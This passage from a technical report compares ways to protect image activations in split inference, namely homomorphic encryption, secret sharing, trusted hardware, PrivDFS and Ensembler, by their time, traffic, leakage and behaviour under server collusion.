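The defences described so far all let the server read some version of the activation. A client can also hide the activation entirely by encrypting it, dividing it into random shares, or sending it only to hardware that the server's operator cannot look inside. These methods leave a decoder with no readable activation, but the purely cryptographic ones require far more time and network traffic.

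### Computing on encrypted activations

Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate with numbers it cannot decrypt. A toy version with the secret key 5 shows the principle. To encrypt the value 3, the client picks a random number, 217, and calculates

5 × 217 + 100 × 3 + 2 = 1,387,

where the 2 is a small random error. It keeps the last three digits and sends the pair (217, 387). To decrypt the pair, the client subtracts 5 × 217 from 387, adds 1,000 to get a positive number, 302, and rounds it to 300, which stands for 3.

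The server can double both numbers to get (434, 774), which decrypts to 604, which stands for 6. If the client has also encrypted 1 as (90, 549), the server can add the pairs to get (524, 323), which decrypts to 703, which stands for 7. The server has calculated 2 × 3 + 1 without learning the 3, the 1 or the 7. An attacker could easily guess a key of 5, but real keys are long lists of numbers.

The error grew from 2 to 4 when the server doubled the pair, and an error above 50 would make the client round to the wrong value. A procedure called bootstrapping shrinks the errors again, but it is slow. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) timed an existing system called Orion and found that bootstrapping took 63% to 82% of the total time. ReLU is also difficult, because the server cannot see which values are negative.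 *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with 0.495*x*² + 0.5*x* + 0.066, which is wrong by up to 0.066 for inputs between −1 and 1.

The server learns only the size of the encrypted messages and details such as when they arrive. The user has to trust the mathematics and the encryption app, which the server's operator may have written. A dishonest server could also return a wrong answer.

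Pacifo applies this to split inference. The client runs the public early layers, encrypts the activation and sends it to the server, which runs the company's private layers. The fastest version took 16.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, but the client ran eight of the network's nine blocks and accuracy was 88.2%. Its traffic was 10.5 MB, about 640 times the size of the unencrypted activation at that cut (4,096 numbers of 4 bytes). With six blocks on the client, accuracy rose to 92.6% and the time to 135 seconds.

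Biswas and colleagues avoid bootstrapping by returning each layer's result to the client, which decrypts it, applies ReLU and encrypts it again. This exposes the company's weights, because a client can learn a layer's constant terms by submitting all zeros and a column of its weights by submitting a single 1 among zeros. The server therefore shuffles the results. For the first layer, the client still learns the weights in an unknown order. This protects them less than it seems to, because reordering a layer's neurons does not change what the network can compute. For later layers, the server shuffles both inputs and outputs, and Biswas and colleagues find that the client learns only how often each weight value occurs.

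### Dividing the activation into random shares

In multi-party computation, each party holds numbers that reveal nothing on their own. Suppose values run from 0 to 255 and then wrap around to 0. To share the value 37, the client gives one party a random number, 200, and the other party 93, because 200 + 93 = 293, which wraps to 37. Each party can multiply its share by a weight of 3, which gives 88 and 23 after wrapping. These add up to 111, or 3 × 37. For ReLU, the parties have to exchange messages, because neither can tell from its own share whether the value is negative.

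The client can be one of the two parties. *Jaguar* (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption for the convolutions and secret shares for ReLU. The client learns only the prediction, and the server learns nothing about the image if both follow the protocol. No outside party has to stay honest, but the client must remain online and exchange a lot of data.

Other systems give the shares to outside servers, so the client can disconnect, but the user then has to trust the servers not to combine them. The traffic is still heavy, at about 1.3 GB per party to run VGG16 in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026). *Federated Inference* (2026) found that the calculations took 50 to 200 times as long as ordinary inference, even on one laptop with no network delay.

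### Running the server part in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the machine's owner cannot read it. The client first requests an attestation, which identifies the software running inside the environment and is signed with the manufacturer's key. If the software is the expected version, the client sends its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the environment.

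Early secure hardware had too little memory for a large network. In 2018, Intel's SGX offered 128 MB of protected memory and could not use a graphics processor. *YerbaBuena* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) therefore ran only the first layers and the final step inside SGX. The activation still passed through unprotected memory, so this was split inference within a single computer. To defend against reconstruction, *YerbaBuena* hid the weights of the first layers and stopped outsiders from querying those layers, which would not help if they came from a public network.

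Current hardware can protect the whole network. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured an overhead of 1% to 3% for well-configured language models on Nvidia's B200, and 30% to 40% for badly configured ones. The overhead for training on eight processors was 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they measured speed but did not test security.

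The overhead for a vision network may differ. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier finding that transfers between the main processor and the graphics processor are an important source of overhead. By Asad and Grunseid's figures, the smile detector's 64 KB activation would take about 35 microseconds to transfer, and each operation sent to the graphics processor would take about 12 microseconds longer than usual. A network with 100 such operations would take an extra 1.2 milliseconds per image, too little for users to notice.

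The operator still sees when messages arrive, how large they are and how long the computation takes. The user must trust the chip makers, the attested software and whoever checked that the software doesn't store or forward the images. A flaw in the chip could expose everything in the protected area. A user who accepts these conditions could send the photograph itself to the protected area, and splitting the network would then be useful only for speed.

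### Time and traffic compared with a plain split

A ResNet-18 processing 224 × 224 pixel images outputs 200,704 numbers, or 0.8 MB, from its first pooling layer. For a plain split at that point, communication would take about 0.03 seconds on Jeong and colleagues' wide-area connection (62.5 MB per second and a 20-millisecond round trip). *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) reports measured round trips of about 80 milliseconds for a split language model over the public internet.

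The table compares this with encrypted systems. *SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) used two-party computation to run SqueezeNet, a small classifier. *NPUFHE* (Changke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a fully encrypted network on an AI accelerator. Hardware and connections vary between the systems, so only large differences in the results are meaningful.

| Protection | Network | Image width | Time per image | Traffic |
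|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain split, calculated) | ResNet-18 | 224 pixels | 0.03 s plus computing | 0.8 MB |
| Encryption and shares (Jeong and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 224 pixels | 15.9 s | 330 MB |
| Encryption and shares (Jeong and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 224 pixels | 51.5 s | 1,009 MB |
| Two-party computation (Balla) | SqueezeNet | ImageNet size | 2.8 s | 440 MB |
| Encryption of the last layers (Li and colleagues) | ResNet-20 | 32 pixels | 16.9 s | 10.5 MB |
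| Full encryption on an accelerator (Changke and colleagues) | ResNet-20 | 32 pixels | 9.9 s | – |
| Encryption with ReLU on the client, 16-bit (Biswas and colleagues) | ResNet-20 | 32 pixels | 189 s | up to 170 MB |
| Full encryption with Orion (Biswas and colleagues) | ResNet-34 | 224 pixels | 3 hours | – |

For the same ResNet-18, Jeong and colleagues' system sends about 400 times as much data as a plain split. A phone that uploads 1.25 MB per second would need over four minutes for the traffic alone. Faster hardware shortens the computing time, and with a graphics processor Biswas and colleagues' system took as little as 25.7 seconds on ResNet-20. The fastest settings can also be less accurate. Their fastest ResNet-20 result on a single processor thread, 114 seconds, uses 8-bit arithmetic, but they report accuracy only for 12 and 16 bits. On ImageNet, accuracy was 70.2% with 16 bits and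 49.5% with 12.

Matching faces is slower still. Changke and colleagues cite an encrypted system, CryptoFace, that needs about 23 minutes to compare two faces.

### The answer can still leak

With homomorphic encryption or two-party computation, only the client needs to learn the prediction. Often, though, someone else needs it too, such as a guard who receives an alert or an insurer who uses a risk score. Encryption cannot hide what the prediction itself reveals to them. Luo and colleagues recovered whole columns of data from final scores alone, and even a perfect smile detector's predictions can help an attacker guess a person's sex.

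Gu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph taken inside a car. The classifier's top five labels included "limousine", "sports car" and "cab", so anyone who read them would know that the picture involved a vehicle. The researchers therefore kept the step that attaches names to the scores inside the protected memory.

The timing of messages can also reveal private information. If a doorbell camera sends an activation only when somebody is at the door, the server's operator learns when the household has visitors.

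### Giving each server part of the activation

*From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents PrivDFS, a method that uses fewer computing resources and sends different parts of the activation to different servers. The client runs one convolutional layer, blurs the output slightly, mixes its channels and adds noise. It then shuffles the channels, rearranges patches of the image and divides the result among several servers, typically three. Each server runs its own ResNet-18 on its part, and the client combines the outputs.

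Each of these parts depends on the image and may reveal something about it, unlike random shares such as 200 and 93. Liu and colleagues trained diffusion models to reconstruct images from these parts. In this table, "similar" means that the attacker trained on a different collection of pictures, and "matching" means that the attacker trained on pictures from the same dataset.

| System | Servers attacked | Attacker's data | CIFAR-10: accuracy, SSIM | CelebA: accuracy, SSIM |
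|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split | 1 of 1 | similar | 96.8%, 0.952 | 91.3%, 0.840 |
| PrivDFS | 1 of 3 | similar | 92.5%, 0.432 | 90.8%, 0.129 |
| PrivDFS | 3 of 6 | similar | 92.4%, 0.436 | 90.7%, 0.134 |
| PrivDFS | 1 of 3 | matching | 92.4%, 0.472 | 90.8%, 0.159 |
| PrivDFS, trained against an attacker | 1 of 3 | matching | 92.3%, 0.268 | 90.4%, 0.111 |

PrivDFS made reconstruction much harder while requiring little computation from the client. To get similar protection by splitting the network at a deep layer, the client would have needed 70 times as many operations on CIFAR-10 and over 90 times as many on CelebA. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than four percentage points compared with a plain split, although the paper's abstract reports "no accuracy loss".

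Liu and colleagues also argue that a single part is uninformative, citing a test in which classifying from one server's output alone was no better than guessing. But that test used outputs meant to be combined. An attacker would train a new classifier on the part, and might well recover the class or the person's sex.

Another of their results suggests that one part can contain most of the picture. In a version where each user has a secret key that determines the shuffling, an attacker with the whole training set reached an SSIM of 0.77 with the right key and 0.19 with the wrong one. But the system had at most 16 keys, and accuracy fell from 91.1% with two keys to 85.0% with 16. An attacker could train 16 decoders and keep the most convincing picture. If the system assigns keys at random, the attacker would need to open about 54 accounts, on average, to obtain training pairs for every key.

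### Hiding which server networks matter

In *Ensembler* (Liu and Xiong, 2024), the client sends the whole activation to ten server networks. It secretly uses the outputs of only three to five of them and runs the last layer itself. An attacker who builds a substitute for the client's part from the wrong combination of networks should get poor reconstructions. Liu and Xiong argue that the attacker would have to try all 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 combinations.

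If each attempt took an hour, as a run of SDAR did, one processor could try every combination in only six weeks. An attacker who knew that the client used four networks could try the 210 possible combinations in nine days.

The tests of Ensembler do not establish much protection either. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack's PSNR from 12.3 dB to at most 6.0 dB and reduced accuracy by 2.1 points. A plain mid-grey picture always scores at least 6.02 dB, so the attacks on Ensembler did worse than a guess that ignores the activation. The attack was weak even without a defence, since He and colleagues reached 37.6 dB or more after a single convolutional layer. On CelebA-HQ faces, Ensembler lowered the best PSNR by less than 1 dB.

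The secret choice also protects only against attackers who build their substitute from the server networks. An attacker who has inputs paired with their activations can train a decoder directly on those pairs. FORA does not use the server part, so the secret choice should not hinder it.

### When two servers collude

The effect of collusion depends on how the client divided the data.

- **Two servers with random shares.** They add their shares and recover every value exactly. If the client shared an activation, they can then run any decoder on it. *Split Happens* (2025), which uses a related technique with two servers, considers an attacker who controls only one of them.
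- **Three servers with shares that all three must add.** Two colluding servers learn nothing, because the missing share could turn their total into any value. Some three-server protocols instead let any two servers recover the data, so a buyer should ask how many servers it takes.
- **PrivDFS with three servers.** Two colluding servers have two thirds of the activation. Liu and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the servers are compromised, and they didn't test this case.
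- **Ensembler on several servers.** Collusion adds little, because each server already has the whole activation.

The smile detector gives a rough idea of the damage to PrivDFS. Its activation has 16,384 numbers, and the photograph has 12,288. If the client part were linear and the activation's numbers were as independent as possible, one server's third would leave at least 6,827 directions in the image undetermined. Two servers together would leave only 1,365, so an image prior would have 80% fewer to fill in. This count ignores noise and ReLU, which would make reconstruction harder, so it is only a reason to test the two-server case.

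The test with three of six servers suggests that extra parts help the attacker very little, but the attack may have been too weak to combine them. A stronger test would use the whole training set to train one decoder on the parts from two of the three servers.

Independence between servers is also difficult to guarantee. If each of three servers had an independent 5% chance of a break-in, the chance that at least two were compromised would be 0.7%. If all three rented machines from one cloud company or ran the same faulty software, that chance could be close to 5%.

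### Choosing a defence

In this table, "fast" means an answer within about a tenth of a second, and "slow" means one that may take several seconds or more. Trained defences, and noise that carries no guarantee for whole images, only make attacks harder, so they suit only pictures that would do little harm if leaked.

| Adversary | Fast, full accuracy | Slow, close to full accuracy | Fast, lower accuracy |
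|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who intercepts messages | Ordinary encryption of the connection | The same | Not needed |
| Server operator, if the user trusts the chip makers | Trusted hardware | Trusted hardware | Not needed |
| Server operator, if the user does not | Run the whole network on the device | Two-party computation with the client, or homomorphic encryption | Noise with a guarantee for whole images, if the task survives it; trained defences for harmless pictures |
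| One of several independent servers | Trusted hardware | Multi-party computation | PrivDFS, for harmless pictures |
| All the servers together | Trusted hardware | Two-party computation with the client, or homomorphic encryption | As for a single operator |
| Server that breaks the protocol | Trusted hardware, after attestation | Full homomorphic encryption, if the client can tolerate wrong answers | No dependable choice |
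| Person who receives the answer | None | None | Less detailed answers, or noise added to them |
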